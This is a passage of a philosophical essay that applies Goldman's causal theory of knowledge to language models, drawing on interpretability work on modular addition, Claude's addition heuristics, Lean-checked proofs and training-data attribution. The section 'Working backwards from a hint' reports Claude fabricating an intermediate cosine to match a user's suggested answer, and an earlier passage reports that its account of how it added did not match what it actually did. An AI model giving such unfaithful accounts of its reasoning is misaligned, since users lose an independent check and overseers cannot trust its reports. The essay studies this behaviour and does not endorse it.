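Vandenburgh suggests that his causal safety condition could extend to mathematics, because it concerns relations between variables, and some of these relations need not be causal. He discusses someone who believes that 47 is prime on the basis of a method that is only 50% accurate. Let P be 1 if a number is prime and M be 1 if the method calls it prime. Although 47 can't fail to be prime, the model covers numbers in general, so P can be 0. Since the method often gives M = 1 when P = 0, the belief is not causally safe. Vandenburgh admits that it is contentious to say that being prime causally affects M.

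*An Application in Epistemology* removes the need for that claim. The seminar handout lets the chain between fact and belief include grounding as well as causation, and concludes that the theory no longer has to exclude non-empirical knowledge. Its approach suits arithmetic well. The numbers in a question cause the model's answer, and they also determine, mathematically, which answer is right:

right answer ⇠ 36 and 59 → internal states → answer "95"

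The dotted arrow represents a mathematical relation, and the solid arrows represent causal ones. The structure is Goldman's Pattern 2, with the two numbers in place of the common cause. Because of the dotted arrow, we need to show only that the model's answer varies with the two numbers as the right answer does, instead of having to find an effect of the number 95.

An experimenter can test whether a model's answer to an addition problem depends in the right way on its representations of the numbers. While the model processes 36 + 59, we replace its internal representation of 36 with its representation of 46, taken from another run. This is an interchange intervention, with ordinary addition as the small causal model. If the answer changes to 105, which is correct for 46 + 59, then it depended on that representation in the right way. If the model had only memorised the text "36 + 59 = 95",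 there would be no reason to expect 105.

### Adding on a circle

Researchers have the most complete account of such a mechanism for a network that does only one kind of sum. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

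The network turned out to treat each number as an angle. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/113. It then combines the angles for a and b with the identities that students learn in trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score based on

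cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is at most 1, and this one reaches 1 only when k(a + b − c) is a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime, that happens only when c is the right answer. A single frequency is a weak guide, though, because some wrong answers come very close to 1. The network therefore adds up the cosines for five frequencies. Here is 60 + 70, with equal weight for each frequency, although the network's own weights differ somewhat:

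| Frequency k | c = 17 (right) | c = 18 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14 the answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as 17, but the other frequencies rule it out.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation and measuring the loss, a number that rises as the network's predictions get worse. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much higher. Removing everything except them lowered it by 70%, so the rest had been making the predictions slightly worse. They also removed the ten directions in the MLP layer that the network uses to compute the logits, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. This raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving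 all 113 answers the same probability.

A complete explanation of this kind, unlike a test score, shows why the method works for every pair of numbers, which means the answer to 60 + 70 could not easily have been wrong. It also comes close to meeting Goldman's demand that a knower reconstruct the important links, because turning through one angle and then another has the same structure as adding on the 113-hour clock. This shared structure is the network's only contact with numbers. Its inputs are arbitrary symbols, so one could equally say that it knows about rotations. Whether it knows anything about 60 and 70 depends on whether sharing a structure with them is enough to be about them, which ablation experiments can't settle.

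### The same answer before and after

In the first 1,400 rounds of training, before it learned to add on a circle, the network memorised its training sums and did badly on all others. From then until about round 9,400, its accuracy on the training sums stayed the same, but removing the five frequencies began to make it do worse on them, so it was gradually coming to rely on the angles. Then it discarded what it had memorised, and its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly to nearly 100%, a late jump of the kind researchers call grokking.

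Suppose that 60 + 70 was among the training sums. The network would have answered "17" at both round 1,400 and round 14,000, but for different reasons. By the standard of *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, the memorised answer seems safe, because the network would hardly have answered the same question differently. By Williamson's standard it looks lucky, if memorising some sums and failing on the rest counts as one method. The comparison with the child who knows only that 7 × 8 = 56 suggests that Williamson's standard is too harsh here. A memorised answer can be knowledge, but only by something like testimony and memory, so the source of the training labels matters. For an answer computed by rotation, the labels matter only in explaining how the mechanism arose.

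Swapping an operand can separate the two stages, provided the new sum was not in the training data, since a memorised table would pass the test on any sum it contains.

The mechanism also depends on how the network is trained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks trained under different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task, and networks without attention used far more frequencies than one-layer transformers. Yet the same trigonometric identities recur. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in image-generating models that learned to add with pictures.

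### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models learn addition from text, and two groups of researchers have described what they learn quite differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that each represents a number as a point on a helix. The helix records the number's size and its position on several circles, such as one that repeats every 10. They propose that the models add by combining two helices, much as the small network combined angles. In a version of the operand swap, copying only the part of an activation that the helix described had nearly the same effect as copying the whole activation.

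In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied single neurons in models of similar size and found what they call a bag of heuristics. Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an operand within a certain range or a result with a certain remainder, and raises the scores of the answers that fit. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a given sum reduced the models' accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

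The two accounts may describe one mechanism at different scales. A neuron that responds to a number's position on a circle of 10 would, viewed alone, seem to follow a rule about last digits. But the accounts suggest different verdicts about knowledge, because "algorithm" sounds like understanding and "bag of heuristics" sounds like luck.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, combines such heuristics to answer 36 + 59. One path estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another computed its last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

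We can turn this into a simple rule, which is to give the number closest to the estimate that has the right last digit. The numbers ending in 5 near 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. Now we change the first operand, either on one path or on both:

| New first operand | Right answer | Estimate changed | Last digit changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 105 | 105 | 95 | 105 |
| 37 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |

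Swapping 36 for 46 tests only the estimate, because both numbers end in 6. An experimenter who made only this swap might conclude that the estimate was the whole mechanism. Swapping 36 for 37 reveals the other path, which depends on the last digit.

### Can a bag of heuristics know a sum?

A model can still know a sum when no single heuristic settles the answer. Many people add in their heads by estimating and then fixing the last digit, and we don't deny that they know the result. Whether the model knows depends on how each heuristic is related to the right answer. The last digit of a sum depends entirely on the last digits of the numbers added, so a heuristic that works it out from them is a partial calculation and can't mislead. A model might also give more weight to answers that are common in its training text, such as round numbers. That would be a proxy, like the grass behind the cow,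 because being common doesn't make a number more likely to be the sum of 36 and 59.

Partial calculations can still give the right answer by luck. The simple rule is correct as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 92 for a sum of 95 is close enough, but if a change in the wording lowered the estimate to 89, the rule would choose 85, which is 4 away, over 95, which is 6 away. The belief would change while the sum stayed the same, and this is the only kind of risk that Clarke-Doane's argument leaves for a mathematical belief.

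An experimenter could measure this risk by finding the state that carries the estimate, lowering it step by step until the answer changes, and comparing the size of that reduction with how much the estimate ordinarily varies across different wordings of the question. If the estimate usually varies by 1, the answer 95 is fairly secure, but if it varies by 6, the model was lucky to get it right, even though both paths worked properly. So a set of heuristics can amount to knowledge of a sum when the ones used for that sum depend on the numbers themselves and leave enough margin for error. The set doesn't have to cover every possible sum, just as a person who knows that 36 + 59 is 95 may make mistakes with ten-digit numbers.

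Some people would also require the model to be able to justify its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, in which one adds 6 and 9, carries the 1 and then adds the tens. This is a sound justification, but Claude did not get the answer that way. Presumably it learned to describe addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately, so its description is not evidence of how it added. The description would still matter if knowing a sum required being able to defend it.

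### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, a problem that was too hard for it. The user claimed to have worked the answer out by hand and got 4. In its written working, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product 4. But the trace of its internal states showed that it had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer.

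Here the arrows run the wrong way. In a real calculation, the number whose cosine we want determines the cosine, and the cosine determines the result. In this one, the suggested result determined the cosine:

user's 4 → cosine "0.8" → answer "4"

A swap would show the difference. If we replaced the model's representation of the user's 4 with that of a 3 and the working changed to 0.6, the answer would have changed even though the problem was the same. In the operand swap, the answer should change, because the correct answer changes too.

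If the user's answer was right, so was the model's. Goldman might even allow that the model knew the answer by testimony, if the user had calculated it and the model had good reason to trust them. The model's working would then be misleading, though its answer would not be right by luck. But someone who gives an answer and asks for a solution usually wants an independent check, and if their answer was wrong, the model would return the mistake with an apparent proof.

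### Proofs that a machine has checked

A proof can be sound no matter how its author found it, and mathematicians often work backwards from the result they want. But each step must hold on its own, and the step with the made-up cosine did not. Some AI systems write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions the proof uses, unless the checker has a fault. Lean's acceptance is therefore very strong evidence for the formal statement, and on a combinatorial account of truth it is nearly all the evidence one could want. The check doesn't show that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary prose, so a person still has to compare the two.

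We also learn little about the model from the check. The model may have understood why the theorem holds, or it may have produced thousands of attempts and kept the one that passed. In the second case, the checker resembles Roland and Cogburn's demon, which lets only correct answers through, although we know how the checker works. The method that could not easily have gone wrong would be the model and checker together, and people who rely on both can know the theorem, just as Sam could with a working calculator. To find out whether the model would have been right without the checker, we could look at the attempts that Lean rejected and how confident the model was in them.

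## Training text as the link between facts and answers

Lean can check a proof no matter who wrote it, but nobody can prove from axioms that Charles Dickens was born in England. A model that correctly says where he was born relies on people who witnessed the birth or looked up a record, on others who repeated what they wrote, and on training that adjusted the model's weights using their text. Goldman's theory covers part of this chain because it includes an account of how people learn from one another.

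### From a witness to a reader

Suppose someone sees that p is true and tells a friend. On Goldman's analysis, the fact causes the witness to believe p, and the belief causes the witness to say so. The friend hears this, infers that the witness believes p, and infers from that that p is true:

p → witness believes p → witness says p → B(witness says p) ⇢ B(witness believes p) ⇢ B(p)

As in the lava case, the dotted arrows represent inferences that also draw on background beliefs, such as the belief that the witness is sincere. The friend knows p because these inferences reconstruct the chain correctly.

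An unbroken causal chain from a fact to a belief doesn't always give knowledge. In Goldman's example, a reporter observes that p is true and reports it to his newspaper, but a printing error makes the story say that p is not true. A reader overlooks the word "not", thinks the paper says p, and believes it. The fact led to the reader's belief through the reporter and the paper. But the reader is wrong about what the newspaper printed, so Goldman denies that he knows p.

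A language model could make the same mistake. Suppose a biography is meant to say "Anna Weber was born in Vienna" but contains a stray "not". A model that learns only which names and places appear together will still associate her with Vienna and later give the right answer. Unlike Goldman's reader, who made one slip, this model would misread every negated sentence, including the accurate ones.

Goldman discusses another case, from John Turk Saunders and Narayan Champawat, that resembles the case of a model with out-of-date training text. Brown truthfully tells Smith that Jones has always owned a Ford. The next day, Jones sells the car and then wins another Ford in a raffle. Smith still correctly believes that Jones owns a Ford, but he doesn't know it, because Jones's owning the old car did not lead to his owning the new one. Similarly, suppose a museum sells its only Monet after a model's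 training text ends, and a stranger then leaves it another in a will. The model will still say that the museum owns a Monet, but it will be right only by luck.

### Knowledge without the evidence

Models usually can't say where they learned a fact. On Goldman's theory, this doesn't rule out knowledge. He knows that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809, and he supposes that he first read this in an encyclopedia he trusted but has since forgotten. He no longer has any beliefs that strongly support the date, but he still knows it because memory preserved his knowledge.

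A model's weights, like Goldman's memory, preserve an answer without its source. But Goldman's memory preserved something he already knew, because he had inferred from the encyclopedia's reliability that the date was right. Training adjusts a model's parameters to predict the next word, which doesn't require inferring whether the author was sincere or well informed. The model may therefore never have had any knowledge for its weights to preserve.

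One reply is that the model makes the inference implicitly. Goldman allows this for people, as when someone hears a fire engine and concludes that there is a fire nearby without consciously reasoning about it. A model might similarly learn to rely more on text that resembles an encyclopedia than on text that resembles fiction. Researchers could test this by inventing facts, putting half of them in each kind of text, and checking which ones the model repeats after training. If it repeated more of the facts from the encyclopedia-like text, that would suggest it has something like a belief that such sources are reliable. It would not have reconstructed how an author came to know a particular birthplace, but ordinary readers of an encyclopedia don't do that either, and Goldman does not require knowers to reconstruct every detail.

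Another reply is that training on text could produce knowledge without a reconstruction. Goldman left his list of knowledge-producing processes open, and suggested that we might even add extrasensory perception if somebody proved that physical facts cause beliefs that way, so we could add training too. But we would still have to exclude the model that ignores "not", presumably by requiring that what the text says about p made the difference to the answer. With or without reconstruction, we need to find out which text produced an answer and whether the model learned from its meaning or only from its words.

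### Whether a model's words are about anything

A model can know something about Dickens only if its word "Dickens" refers to him. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave an influential reason to doubt that it does. They define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and argue that a model trained only on text can't learn this relation because it has no perceptual contact with the things speakers talk about.

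Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that people refer to things they have had no contact with. They imagine ants at a picnic whose trail happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved this, and Luke has read nothing else about Peano. Luke has still said something false about Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing.

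A model's training text has the same history, whether or not the model has access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the main question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the words. They leave this open because membership might require an intention to use words as others do, and some philosophers deny that models have intentions. They warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children, who use names successfully without a clear idea of a speech community.

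Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a model's words could refer even if it has no beliefs or intentions. If a page of a Shakespeare biography falls into a photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because it inherits its reference from the original. They extend this to new sentences by arguing that a model passes on a general property of its training text, its intelligibility. Their rough test is whether a model would produce text with the property if trained on text that has it, but not if trained on text that lacks it. A model trained on gibberish would almost certainly produce gibberish.

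Lederman and Mahowald present a difficulty for the view that a model's words inherit their reference from its training text. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and state true facts about that person under a made-up name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Reign of Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, but presumably no training document calls him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference. Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him. On the view that a system has beliefs and intentions whenever they explain its behaviour well, this is evidence that models have them.

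Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière propose instead that models come to refer mainly through later training on human feedback, in which people hold the models' outputs to a standard of truth. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this training also seem to produce meaningful text.

Reference is much easier to achieve than knowledge. Luke refers to Peano while being wrong about him, and Lederman and Mahowald point out that a false sentence can be intelligible. Their test is about intelligibility, but we can adapt it to knowledge by asking about a particular fact, such as whether the model would have given a different birthplace for Dickens if the training text had stated a different one. This matters even if a model is only a kind of library, because someone who asks it where Dickens was born receives an author's testimony only if the answer came from what an author wrote.

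### Counting and deleting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied how much a model's answers depend on its training text. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The largest version of BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

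Questions about rare facts might be harder in general, so Kandpal and colleagues measured people's accuracy on a second set of questions. People given the relevant background text were most accurate on questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, the opposite of the models' pattern.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They sampled 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a sampled question, and trained a second model on the rest. The deleted documents made up about 30% of the collection. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many documents, but changed little on those with few, which the first model had mostly answered wrongly. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably lowered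 its accuracy somewhat.

The experiment shows that correct answers depend on text that mentions the subject and the answer together, but it doesn't show that the text must state the fact. Kandpal and colleagues examined a sample of 300 of these documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained some relevant information. The deletions therefore also removed many pages that mentioned Dante and Florence for other reasons.

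*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, finds that rare facts remain a problem for language models and that current evaluation practices obscure it. When few documents mention a fact, a correct answer is more likely to be a guess, and a model's average score doesn't show which answers are guesses.

### Words that occur together

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tested directly for shortcuts like the one that ignores "not". They considered three: repeating a sentence from the training text, choosing the word that most often appears with the question's wording, and choosing the word that most often appears with the question's subject. A model using the third might ignore the word "born" and give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, because Chicago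 is the place that appears most often with his name in the text they studied.

It would have been too expensive to retrain the models on altered text, so they estimated what would have happened from the text as it was. If X is the supposed cause, such as Chicago's being Obama's most frequent companion, and Y is the model's answer, they used the formula

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

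where do(X) means setting X by intervention and Z stands for other factors that affect both X and Y. In other words, they compared cases in which Z was the same and then averaged the results. To test the third habit, they compared the word that appears most often with a subject with the next most frequent one, in the same question. They also wrote 194 altered wordings to which the usual answer would probably be wrong. For example, they changed "X is located in Y" to "X was constructed outside of Y".

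The effects on two sizes of BERT are in percentage points. An effect of 10 means the model chose the word the habit predicts 10 points more often than it chose the comparison word.

| Habit | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a sentence from the training text | 2.95 | 4.14 |
| Chooses the word most frequent with the wording | 12.42 | 9.27 |
| Chooses the word most frequent with the subject | 18.54 | 19.81 |

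These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the cause and the answer, which Elazar and colleagues acknowledge they can't test. The largest effects are hard to interpret because they combine ordinary questions with altered ones. BERT completing "Paris, the capital of" with "France" counts as an effect of the frequent pairing, but a model that had learned the fact from a clear statement would give the same answer. Completing "Paris is not the capital of" with "France" is much better evidence that the model ignores the wording. BERT dates from 2018, so these estimates are weak evidence about current models, but the method works for any model whose training text is available.

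Elazar and colleagues think a model that has never read where Enrico Fermi was born can reasonably guess Rome from his Italian name. But they took their facts from a database based on Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text, so the models had the chance to learn them.

### The passages that move an answer

Statistics like these concern a model's general habits. Training-data attribution tries to identify the particular passages that influenced a particular answer. Ideally, researchers would remove one passage, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed, but they can't do this for hundreds of millions of passages. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. If L is the loss on a text, then training on one more passage changes the loss on a question by approximately

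−∇L(question) · H⁻¹∇L(passage)

The gradient ∇L measures how the loss changes as each parameter changes, and the matrix H corrects for how the loss curves. If a passage and a question have similar gradients, training on the passage changes the parameters in a way that also improves the answer.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version called TrackStar that needs little enough computation to run on a whole training collection. It compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and scales it to length 1. Without the scaling, long, irrelevant passages tend to score highest. Suppose gradients had only two numbers and the question's gradient was (3, 4). A short relevant passage with gradient (6, 8) would score 3×6 + 4×8 = 50, while a long irrelevant one with gradient (30, 0) would score 90. After scaling,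 the relevant passage would score 1 and the irrelevant one 0.6.

For each of about 5,400 facts, TrackStar was used to find the ten most influential passages in C4, the collection of 365 million passages on which a model with 8 billion parameters had been trained. Its results were compared with those of two ordinary search methods that don't use the model. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question and answer, and Gecko compares numerical representations of their meaning.

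The researchers used another model to check whether each passage stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on the passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a passage in the top ten that states them | Average rise in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

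The search methods were much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages that TrackStar found affected the answer much more. Chang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Wikipedia sentences already labeled as stating each fact. Training on one of these raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52% on average, compared with 0.90% for the sentences that TrackStar chose.

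Many of the influential passages were about someone else with a similar name. For example, when the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The next was a comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in its title. Neither mentions Shumye. The model probably associated an Ethiopian first name with Ethiopia's capital, in which case its answer was a lucky guess.

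A passage can also be good evidence for an answer without stating it. The model gave Dutch as the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, and the most influential passage said that he was born in Amsterdam to parents with Dutch names. A person could reasonably infer his language from that, and Goldman might count the result as knowledge. An answer is therefore not necessarily lucky just because the passage behind it doesn't state it directly.

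Chang and colleagues also examined the 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. In 28.5% of these cases, at least one influential passage stated the model's answer, often because the question had more than one right answer (Ricky Gervais, for example, is both an actor and a comedian). Much more often, the passages shared only part of a name with the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing.

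One reason to be cautious about these results is that the extra training step measures what would change the finished model, which may differ from what taught it the fact. If the model read many statements of a fact early in training, another one may have almost no effect because there is little left to learn. Chang and colleagues suggest this explanation for some very common facts. A passage could therefore have been essential to the answer and still get a low score. Goldman's theory depends on the actual history, so applying it requires identifying the passage that taught the model.

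Second, the methods are noisy. For the correct answer that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top-ranked passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. An older method, TRAK, did fairly well at finding the right sentence among 300 candidates but failed almost completely when Chang and colleagues tested it on 19.6 million.

TrackStar's passages were also more likely to state the fact in larger models and later in training, so better models may rely more on actual statements. But even in the largest model, the passages that influenced an answer were often different from those that stated the fact. This is a problem for Fierro and colleagues' suggestion that a model's belief could be justified by tracing it to training data that states it. A search engine can often find such a passage, but the model may have got its answer from somewhere else.

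### Two ways to learn a birthplace

Several years before these attribution studies, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) reported in *E-BERT* that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. But Jean is a typical French name, and BERT gave Italian as the native language of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

Poerner and colleagues removed the questions whose subject's name gave the answer away, and BERT's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. They also made a version of BERT that replaced the person's name with a vector learned from Wikipedia's text about that person and the links to their page, so the model didn't see how the name was spelled. Removing the same questions lowered this version's accuracy only from 29.1% to 28.2%. Information about the person was therefore enough to answer many of the questions, but this doesn't show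 that the original BERT had that information.

Now suppose that two models correctly answer "Italy" when asked where Giulia Rossi was born. Both trained on a collection that includes one page about her, which says that she was born in Italy. The first learned the answer from that page. The second learned nothing from it and answered "Italy" because most of the people called Rossi in its training text come from Italy. An accuracy test can't tell the models apart, but changing the training text and retraining them could:

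| Change to the training text | Answer of the model that used the page | Answer of the model that used the surname |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the page about her | Probably still Italy | Italy |
| Make the page say Argentina | Argentina | Italy |
| Make the pages about other Rossis say Argentina | Italy | Argentina |
| Call her Emily Clark on her page and in the question | Italy | Another country |

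Deleting the page is the least useful experiment, because the first model can still answer from the surname, which acts like a backup route in a network. Rewriting the page avoids this problem by making the two routes lead to different answers. A model that used both might then give either answer, depending on which route was stronger, so the researchers would have to make the other changes as well.

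Each row requires a new training run, but one run can test facts about many people. Kandpal and colleagues deleted the documents for hundreds of questions at once, and researchers could similarly change hundreds of birthplaces, as long as the changes didn't alter the general link between surnames and countries.

Some methods take less computation than retraining but provide weaker evidence. If the passages TrackStar ranks highest are all about other people called Rossi, the model probably used the surname. If they include the page about Giulia, the model may have learned from that page. Training the finished model for one step on a page that says "Argentina" would show only that it can learn a new birthplace, which both models could do. Patching also avoids retraining, but, as with Dickens, it may show only that the name alone could have produced the answer.

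Even if the first model passes every test in the table, it may be no better off than the model that learned a building's location from a writer who made it up. The author of the page might have guessed "born in Italy" from Giulia Rossi's name, in which case the first model's answer would rest on the same guess as the second model's. Other pages with the same claim would not be further evidence if their authors had all copied the first page. To rule out a guess, someone would have to find out where the author got the birthplace, for example by looking for a birth certificate or an interview.
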